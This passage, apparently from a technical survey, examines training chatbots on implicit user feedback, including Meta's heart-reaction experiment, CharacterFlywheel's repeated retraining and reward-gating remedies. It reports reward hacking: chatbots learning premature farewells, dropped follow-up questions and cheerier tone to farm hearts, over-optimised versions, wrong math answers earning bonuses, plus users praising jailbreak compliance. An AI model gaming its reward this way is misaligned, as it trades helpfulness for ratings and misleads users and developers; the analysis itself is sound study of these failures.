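In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) sought to locate the bad turns so that an online shopping service could pass its least satisfied customers to human staff during their chats. The service knew only whether customers had been satisfied with whole sessions.

Their model outputs a change in satisfaction after each turn, and the running score is the sum of these changes. The researchers trained it without labeling individual turns. They drew one satisfied and one dissatisfied session at random, and the model received a reward of 1 if the satisfied session ended with the higher score and −1 otherwise.

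The dataset had only 1,294 sessions, 840 of them satisfying. On held-out test sessions, the model reached an AUROC of 0.859, meaning it ranked a satisfying session above an unsatisfying one about 86% of the time. It beat models trained directly on the session labels, and its lead grew when the models had to judge a chat several turns before the end, as the service needed.

A model can predict the total correctly and still assign it to the wrong turns, and the study had no turn-level labels to check for this. When the researchers removed information about what the customer wanted, the AUROC fell to 0.783, lower than the 0.826 they got by removing the words of the conversation. Some of the model's skill therefore seems to come from the topic of the request, the shortcut described earlier. The topic is useful for finding customers who need a person, but not for improving a chatbot's replies.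 Liang and colleagues left retraining the customer service system to future work.

### Using what users say next

A user's next message is a more direct clue, because it usually concerns the reply just before it. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend collected over 170,000 such reactions from chat logs and trained models on them. Liu, Zhang and Choi adopted their method in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and got less encouraging results.

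They used two collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats, while users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly testing models against one another. Following the earlier work, they sorted each user message after the first into one of six classes:

- praise;
- a repeated or rephrased request;
- a complaint with a correction;
- a complaint without one;
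- a request for missing information;
- no feedback.

The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. Two of them labelled the same sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.60 for the six classes and 0.74 when they merged the four negative ones.

They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, do the same job. With an improved prompt, it chose the correct class out of six for 49% of messages, up from 22% with the earlier one. When it only had to detect whether a message contained feedback, it found 36% of the messages that did, and 61% of those it flagged did contain feedback. In a test with three classes, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, so a developer who rewarded the replies before those messages would mostly be rewarding replies that users hadn't praised.

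Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In the hand-labelled LMSYS chats, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with an automatic classifier, which labelled 83% of WildChat messages after the fifth turn as retries with feedback. Users who get what they want tend to leave, so these results don't necessarily mean that models get worse as chats get longer.

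Praise was less trustworthy than complaints. Liu and colleagues used a toxicity detector to score 1,000 user messages from each of several groups. In both LMSYS and WildChat, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read some of them and found that users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many were attempts at jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules), and users praised the model to get it to go further. The requests before praise were also vaguer and simpler than average in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Complaints were seldom about refusals, which made up less than 3% of replies in every group. Still, praise in the next message shows which reply pleased the user, while a thumbs-up at the end of the chat does not.

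Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. When a user had complained about a reply, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new one, either from scratch or after seeing the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. For comparison, they also trained the models on new replies to random requests, and used KTO to train them on the users' original praise and complaints. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data. The two tests use different scales.

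| Training | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Complex requests: Vicuna | Complex requests: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies after complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies after complaints, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

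Using the complaint gave the best scores on short questions, but on complex requests both models did better when they imitated replies written without the complaint. The LMSYS data gave the same result for complex requests, while on short questions the complaint helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Their other results support this. When a reward model judged replies against the original request alone, those written with the user's complaint beat those written from scratch only 19% of the time in LMSYS and 9% in WildChat. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. The complaint made the replies fit what one user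 wanted, but the trained models were given only that user's first message.

In their later work on complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with the vegan recipe will learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a language model check whether each complaint would apply to all users who asked the same question, and dropped the ones that would not.

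Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its own reply in response to a user's complaint, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite. During training, they also showed the model a short summary of each user's past conversations, so that it could learn to offer vegan recipes to people who want them. On held-out WildChat conversations, an AI judge preferred the original model's replies to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of cases. This rose to 46.3% after training on rewrites made without seeing the complaint, and to 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it. Users' complaints therefore accounted for less than a third of the gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard test that ignores who the user is, the complaints added almost nothing (35.2% with them, 34.7% without).

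The gain also depended on removing bad data. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality examples, including rewrites that a conventional reward model scored below the original reply. Without this filtering, training improved scores on the two kinds of test by only 2.5 and 3.3 points, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with it. The reward model seems to have largely determined which complaints were treated as valid.

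Complaints were more clearly useful when they pointed to an error that anyone could check. In a separate experiment, simulated users told a model which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, but not how to fix it. Training on the model's revisions raised its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment assigned credit within a single reply, and the simulated users always identified the wrong step correctly because they relied on human labels of each step.

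### Learning from the user's finished work

Some users correct the model's output. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train a tool at Tencent Cloud that suggests code as programmers type. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. It tracks what the programmer puts between these two markers until the programmer moves on, then treats the result as what the tool should have suggested. Language models cut this code down to the length of one suggestion and filter out errors. The team trained the tool to imitate 50,000 of these examples, without thumbs ratings.

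Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% overall, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. The team kept changing its method during those months, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone. Programmers can also accept code that later turns out to be faulty, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the finished code is sometimes a quick workaround.

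Credit assignment is easy here because the correction appears in the same place as the suggestion. In a project that lasts days or weeks, it is much harder to tell which suggestion contributed to the finished code, and Dong and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The method also needs a user who can and will fix the mistake. A shop clerk who edits the assistant's draft before sending it could supply these corrections, but a customer who doesn't know the refund rules could not.

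### Hints in place of a single score

Even a developer who knows which turn went wrong can learn little from a number about what to do instead. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8. They train a model to write replies that match a given comment, then ask it for replies that would earn a favorable comment. In their first experiments, this worked at least as well as strong score-based methods.

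The problem is worst for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training runs in which a single attempt at a programming task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. The company behind the Cursor code editor, Cursor has also retrained its Composer models on live use as often as every five hours. For Composer 2.5, it kept the reward for the whole attempt and added corrections at particular points. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the correction works like this:

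1. The model gets the error message "Tool not found" and carries on. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward.
2. The developer goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint into the context, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
3. The same model, now with the hint, acts as a teacher. It gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a tool that exists.
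4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards the teacher's, for that turn only.

Cursor used such hints for tool errors, coding style and communication, but it reports no test that separates their effect from that of the other changes in Composer 2.5. The method also requires a person or another model to find the mistake and write a good hint.

The shop could do this for its refund chats. Wherever the assistant had agreed to a late refund, the shop would insert a reminder that claims close 30 days after delivery, see how the assistant answers with it, and train the assistant to give that answer without the reminder. If the shop also kept training on customers' ratings, they would work against the reminders by pushing the assistant towards agreeing to late refunds.

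## Training on heart reactions: a live experiment at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it, so Meta knows which reply they liked. Han and colleagues turned these hearts into a reward, trained the chatbot on it and tested the result on live users. They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

### Why hearts

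The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, but Meta AI has enough traffic to make up for that. To test the link with satisfaction, the team checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They fitted a logistic regression that controlled for how many prompts and image requests each person made on that first day.

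Users whose first-day rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. If 20% of users normally stay, the odds are 1 to 4, and 8% higher odds would mean that 21.3% stay.

That link is weak, because ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of heart reactions. The largest gain in the experiment was 0.028 percentage points. Based on the regression, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, and only if hearts cause people to stay. More likely, people who enjoy the chatbot both leave hearts and come back.

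### What the reward model could predict

The reward model, P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It takes in up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, and estimates the probability that the user will give the reply a heart. Hearts were most common when users were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users also often left them to end a conversation warmly, so many of the replies that P[Love] scored highest were emotional or were farewells, such as one with the words "know you're loved" at the end.

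P[Love] was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with reply length, so it avoided the common fault of favoring longer replies.

P[Love] was much better at comparing whole models. The team had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tried those versions on users. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80.

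This result doesn't guarantee that P[Love] is a safe reward. Averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels out many errors in the scores of single replies. Training amplifies such errors because it favors the replies with the highest P[Love] scores, including those whose scores are too high.

### Three rewards, each with its own prompts

The policy started as the instruction-tuned, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Han and colleagues trained it on three rewards at once: a helpfulness model fitted to annotators' comparisons, a safety model, and P[Love]. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one, or 0%, 9% and 23% of the total weight.

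Each reward applied to a different set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] scored replies to prompts from ordinary users. The optimiser, called CRRAFT, came from Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*. In outline, it handles each prompt like this:

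1. The policy writes several replies, in this case four.
2. The optimiser discards any reply that shows too much drift from the starting model.
3. The reward model for that set of prompts scores the remaining replies, and the optimiser keeps the best one.
4. Training makes that reply more likely, with a larger push if it scores well above a reference reply to the same prompt.

The team repeated this for about 10,000 steps. The weights determined how strongly each set of prompts influenced the policy. On the prompts for hearts, the optimiser chose among the four replies by P[Love] alone, so it could favour a charming but useless reply. The helpfulness reward could counteract this only through other prompts.

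### The penalty for drift

The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. With $\pi$ for the current policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If training has doubled the probability of a reply, the logarithm for that reply is 0.69, and if training has made it ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the replies the current policy writes, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. One round of picking the best of $n$ replies produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for four replies.

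A developer can subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, as in the basic training loop, or set a limit on it. Han and colleagues describe their constraint as a KL penalty, but in CRRAFT's second step it works as a cutoff: the optimiser drops any reply whose own log-ratio is too high.

Limiting drift helps because a reward model is most reliable on replies like those it was trained on. The further the policy moves from them, the more likely a high score is to be wrong. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score first rose and then fell. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along that curve without changing its shape, much as ending training sooner would have, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that have no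 separate reward model.

The more recent advice from Aouad and colleagues, to let drift grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, rests on their finding that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. More drift helps only until $K$ reaches $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

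Gradient regularisation is one alternative to the KL penalty. It steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty worked "decently well", but gradient regularisation usually worked better, especially with weak reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large training runs succeeded without any KL penalty. The penalty's basic limitation, according to the paper, is that it restricts the damage a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward.

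For hearts that limitation matters a great deal, because even a perfect prediction of hearts would not be a measure of helpfulness.

### What changed when users met the new versions

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
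| Heart rate compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, fairly close to the real increases in hearts, so P[Love] still predicted hearts after the policy had trained on it. Although users left more hearts, some other measures got worse.

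The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of these scores mean little. Only differences between scores matter in a reward model trained on comparisons, and adding 10 to every score would shrink the larger loss from 16% to 2%. Converting the differences into preference rates is more informative. A gap of 0.07 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. A company that ships improvements of a few percent would notice the larger decline, but most users probably would not notice it in a single chat.

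Han and colleagues attribute the decline to competition. The policy can drift only a limited amount, so moving towards hearts leaves less drift for helpfulness. Their experiment can't separate this from direct harm, in which the replies that attract hearts are themselves less helpful. A fourth version, with the same extra weight on a harmless additional task, would have shown how much of the loss was due to competition alone.

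Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts, but tripling the weight on hearts did not raise the violation rate further. According to the paper's introduction, training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This fairly describes the moderate version's helpfulness, but not the aggressive version's.

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by at most 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, emotional uses that had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data.

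### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often leave a heart when they have got what they came for and are about to go. A farewell is therefore evidence that the user is satisfied, as long as it comes in response to the user's leaving. But a policy trained on P[Love] can produce farewells even when the user isn't satisfied.

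Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When a user said that their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The reply that P[Love] scored higher left out the question, offered encouragement and listed resources. In another conversation, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw these farewells mostly when the prompt was unclear, presumably because the chatbot had no useful answer to give instead.

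The paper lists the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat itself in this way. But the example of a premature goodbye in reply to a greeting comes from a comparison between the baseline and the moderate version. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's extra hearts and about three fifths of its extra farewells. On these figures, lowering the weight on hearts reduced the extra farewells without removing them, and reduced the extra hearts by a larger proportion.

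Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts and the loss in helpfulness. If every extra farewell was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, as in the training data, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, out of the 28% that the aggressive version gained. If the extra farewells were equally common on the prompts used to measure helpfulness, each would have to score about 12 points below an ordinary reply to lower the average by 0.25. The more cheerful tone and the missing questions probably mattered more for both results, but they are harder to count than the word "bye", and it is less obvious whether a cheerful reply is a fault.

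The drift penalty was never likely to prevent the farewells. If the aggressive version had differed from the baseline only in how often it said "bye", the divergence between them would have been

$$0.028\log\frac{0.028}{0.0072} + 0.972\log\frac{0.972}{0.9928} \approx 0.017,$$

less than 3% of the 0.64 produced by picking the best of four replies once. A limit strict enough to rule out this change would rule out almost any learning. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small divergence.

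Selection among four replies can also spread a habit quickly. A policy that says "bye" in 0.72% of its replies will include at least one farewell in 2.8% of its sets of four. If farewells had always scored highest, one round of selection on every prompt would have raised the farewell rate to the aggressive version's final level. The rate rose no higher over thousands of steps, so farewells must often have lost to other replies, or the other two rewards must have limited them. *CharacterFlywheel*, from a separate team at Meta, reports a similar bias towards endings in thumbs-up data and rejects direct reinforcement learning on such signals.

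### How certain the gains are

With a million prompts per version and a baseline rate of 0.1%, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these counts would be roughly the square root of their sum. For the moderate version that is $\sqrt{1000+1097} \approx 46$, so the 95% interval for its 97 extra hearts runs from 7 to 187, a gain of 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval for the aggressive version's 280 extra hearts runs from 186 to 374.

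Han and colleagues calculated their intervals in this way, but they had randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. A user who likes leaving hearts may leave several, all in the version they were assigned. The test therefore contains fewer independent observations than prompts, and the true intervals are wider. *Measuring e-Commerce Metric Changes in Online Experiments* (2022) describes the same mismatch in tests that randomise shoppers but analyse single purchases.

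Treating repeated observations of the same user as independent can greatly increase the rate of false alarms. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) repeatedly split Facebook users into two groups that received identical treatment, so any significant difference was a false alarm. An analysis that treated each observation as independent should have produced false alarms 5% of the time, but with two weeks of search data it produced them nearly 50% of the time. Resampling whole users, with all of their observations, brought the rate back to about 5%.

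The moderate version's gain stops being significant if the variance is only 17% higher than it would be if hearts were independent. A small amount of clustering could raise it that much. For example, the baseline's variance would be about 17% higher if 830 of its 1,000 hearts came from people who left one each and the other 170 came from 85 people who left two each. The variance of a total is roughly the sum of the squares of each person's number of hearts, which here is $830 + 85\times 4 = 1{,}170$ instead of 1,000. If the moderate version's hearts were clustered to the same degree, its gain would no longer be significant.

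For the aggressive version, the variance would have to be about nine times higher, as it would be if everyone who left hearts left nine. That seems unlikely as an average, but a few people who leave many hearts could raise the variance as much. If five people left 45 hearts each and the others left one, the variance would be about 11 times higher. The 28% gain is therefore probably real, though the published interval understates the uncertainty about its size.

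Counting hearts per prompt is also a problem when a model tends to close conversations, because shorter conversations can raise the rate without adding hearts. Suppose users hold 1,000 conversations of ten replies each and leave 10 hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If a new version shortens the conversations to eight replies and users still leave 10 hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. This probably isn't the whole explanation at Meta, because the moderate version dropped about as many follow-up questions as the aggressive one and gained far less. Counting hearts per user would deal with both this problem and the clustering.

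### Counting hearts only when the reply is helpful

Han and colleagues suggest a remedy and leave it to future work. Instead of mixing the rewards, the developer would optimise for hearts on condition that the helpfulness score is high. With $h$ for the helpfulness score and $c$ for a chosen threshold, the reward would be

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} P[\text{Love}] & \text{if } h(x,y) \ge c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

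They expect the helpfulness model to accept "bye" when the user is ready to leave and reject it otherwise. The change would need few additions, because Xu and colleagues' optimiser can already discard replies that break a constraint before it picks the one with the highest reward. Their chat training used separate judges to check for factual errors and needless refusals.

Experiments in mathematics support the idea. *H$^2$R* (2026) tested whether a model should still receive extra reward for its working when its final answer was wrong. It counted a wrong answer as reward hacking if the working still earned at least three of the four points needed for the full bonus.

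| When the model earned the bonus | Reward hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only for correct answers | 0.0% | 45.65% |
| Soft gate on correctness | 18.7% | 41.30% |
| No gate | 34.2% | 39.13% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports the same experience and advises developers to add such a gate rather than keep adjusting weights. It adds that the method fails if responses almost never pass the gate, because the model then gets no reward to learn from.

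In these experiments, the gate depended on answers that a program could check. A helpfulness score is instead another model's prediction. It has no natural threshold, and its values may not be comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues offer a reasonable solution to the comparability problem. They convert each score into the estimated probability that a reply beats a reference reply to the same prompt. The developer could then require a probability of at least 0.5, so that hearts count only for replies estimated to be at least as helpful as the reference.

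Another option is to multiply the two scores. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, studied rewards for brevity. When they added such a reward to the main one, the policy quickly shortened its replies and did worse at the task, whatever the weight. Multiplying the rewards avoided this, because a bad reply gained little from being short. They argue that multiplication suits continuous scores better than a hard threshold does.

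In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored replies from the AI search tool of the social network RedNote. They multiplied a score for qualities users like, such as brevity and variety, by a factor that falls sharply if a reply fails on facts, basic quality or format. In live tests, the share of searches that users had to repeat fell by 2.81%, and a measure of how often they made real use of the answers rose by 1.03%. The tests compared the new system with the previous production system, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplication.

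The two designs can treat a farewell differently. Suppose a customer of the shop asks, "What about the other one?" The assistant can ask which order they mean, with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a 2% chance of a heart, or wish them a lovely day, with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a 5% chance. Ranking by P[Love] alone selects the goodbye. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.012 for the question and 0.010 for the goodbye, so the question ranks higher. If the goodbye's chance of a heart were 7%, its product would be 0.014 and it would rank higher instead. A helpfulness threshold of 0.5 rejects the goodbye in both cases.

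A gate would probably have stopped the chatbot from saying "bye" in reply to gibberish or a greeting. It would do less to prevent the other changes, because P[Love] alone would rank the replies that pass. On the refund question, the softened no and the plain no might both pass, and the softened one might then rank higher. The gate would block the wrong yes only if the helpfulness model could detect that the deadline had passed, since P[Love] is a poor measure of factual accuracy. The gate might not bring back the follow-up questions either. If annotators were indifferent to whether a reply ended with a question, both kinds of reply would pass, and P[Love] would still favor the ones that closed the conversation.

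## Retraining repeatedly on live users

Han and colleagues trained on hearts that users had already given, tested the results and did not repeat the process. A developer who does repeat it trains version 2 on conversations with version 1, version 3 on conversations with version 2, and so on. Each version then affects what the next one learns from, so a bias too small to notice in one round can grow over many.

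### How a model shapes its next training data

The simplest effect is missing data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that when a system recommends films or products, only the recommended items get feedback. Adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data hides the problem. Likewise, once the shop's assistant has stopped giving the plain no, customers can't rate that reply, so the shop would never find out if they had come to prefer it. A test set drawn from recent chats wouldn't include the plain no either.

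Style carries over as well, because a language model tends to continue in the manner of the conversation so far. In a *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, Meta's team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in its training prompts. When the prompts come from live traffic, earlier versions of the chatbot wrote many of those turns.

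The audience can change too. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started from an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. On new questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In a smaller model, pooling the two audiences' feedback cut the difference from 32% to 4%. The audiences were deliberately lopsided, and nobody has yet shown that people would switch models because of differences like these. But the experiment shows how a chatbot could end up being trained mainly on feedback from people who like it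 if its critics stop using it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out when such a loop settles down. Let $f_t$ be the score that the model predicts for a reply in round $t$. Users' actual response is partly a stable signal $f^*$, which does not depend on the model, and partly an effect of the model's own prediction. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the strengths of these two parts and $\delta$ for a penalty on large scores, retraining gives

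$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Suppose customers' own liking for a warm goodbye is worth 1 point, so $\alpha f^* = 1$. The higher the assistant scores goodbyes, the more it uses them and the more customers get used to them, which adds $\beta = 0.5$ points to the next score for every point of the current one. Without a penalty, the score goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and levels off at 2, double the original liking. If $\beta$ is 1.2, the score goes from 0 to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and keeps growing. Adding a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ makes it level off at $1/(1.5-1.2)$, or about 3.3.

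Hardt proves that with a large enough penalty, retraining converges on the direction of the stable signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. This helps if the stable signal is quality, as in the paper's example of predicting how long people will watch a video. But late customers want to hear yes whatever the assistant has told them before, so their wish is also a stable signal, and the penalty would not keep the shop's assistant from converging on it.

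### Whether small biases grow in practice

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that biased replies influence people's decisions, which in turn affect the text and feedback used to train the next model, so that biases deepen with every generation.

Experimental results are more mixed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the new model simply imitated that output, the trait usually faded or stayed about the same. In one of the rare cases where the trait grew, adding two more examples to the 24 that had introduced it made it fade instead. When the models learned from free-form documents rather than chat replies, the trait clearly grew in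 only 12 of 270 runs.

Results differed for preference training, in which the researchers used DPO to make each model prefer its predecessor's replies to the original model's. When each round continued from the previous model, traits could reliably grow, in some runs to an extreme. When each round started again from the original model, they mostly did not. The experiments had no users and assumed that people always prefer the newest model's replies, and the DPO runs did not include sycophancy. Still, the results suggest that a developer who retrains on preferences should restart from the same original model each time.

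Restarting doesn't help if the training data still contains the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that ran through several releases. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, goblins also became more common in replies without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI later found many goblin mentions in the examples that GPT-5.5 had been trained to imitate.

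The reward here was for a personality rather than for user ratings, but ratings could start the same process. A single mention of a goblin in a reply is harmless and even charming, so few people would press thumbs-down because of it.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed public record of repeated retraining on live users is *CharacterFlywheel*. Meta's chatbot plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. A typical round after the launch went like this:

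1. The team samples recent conversations, filters them for safety and privacy, and removes near-duplicates. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. The team trains reward models on their choices.
3. Several models write replies to recent user messages. The team keeps the highest-scoring ones as examples to imitate.
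4. Training starts from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The model first imitates the examples, then gets a small correction by DPO, and finally goes through reinforcement learning with the annotators' preferences as the main reward.
5. The team compares the candidates offline and runs a seven-day A/B test of the best one, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from users' conversations with the latest version had 10.6% higher engagement depth than one trained on older prompts.

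The A/B tests measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period that a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The table gives the change in each for the eight versions after launch. The last two columns give win rates, one for conversations with users and one for conversations with Meta's staff and contractors. The win rate is how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's.

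| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

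Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements in both breadth and depth, but by these figures only six were. Version 8 lost a little breadth, though well within the margin of error, and version 12 lost depth.

### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with actual users. The team attributes this to over-optimisation, saying that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The low win rate on internal traffic should have been a warning. The fall in depth is only just significant, with a 95% interval from −5.6% to −0.2%, but even if the true change was zero, the version that the reward model scored highest brought no gain.

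Milder signs had appeared before the launch, when annotators compared each version with the one before and preferred the new one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model's win rates for the same versions were 53.6% to 57.6%. On average, they exceeded 50% by about five times as much as the annotators' rates did. Some of that gap is harmless, because a reward model counts even a tiny difference in score as a win, while people who see little difference will often disagree. The reward model's win rate is therefore a poor guide to how much better people will find a new version.

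After version 12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and engagement recovered. But in the results table, version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and still had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also passed 65% and done well, so a 65% ceiling would have blocked two of the best versions along with the failed version 12.

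The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The team has seen only one failure, so it can't know whether a large gap would predict future ones either. But the check makes sense, because if a policy has really improved, a reward model should usually prefer it in both kinds of conversation.

### Why the team did not train directly on thumbs

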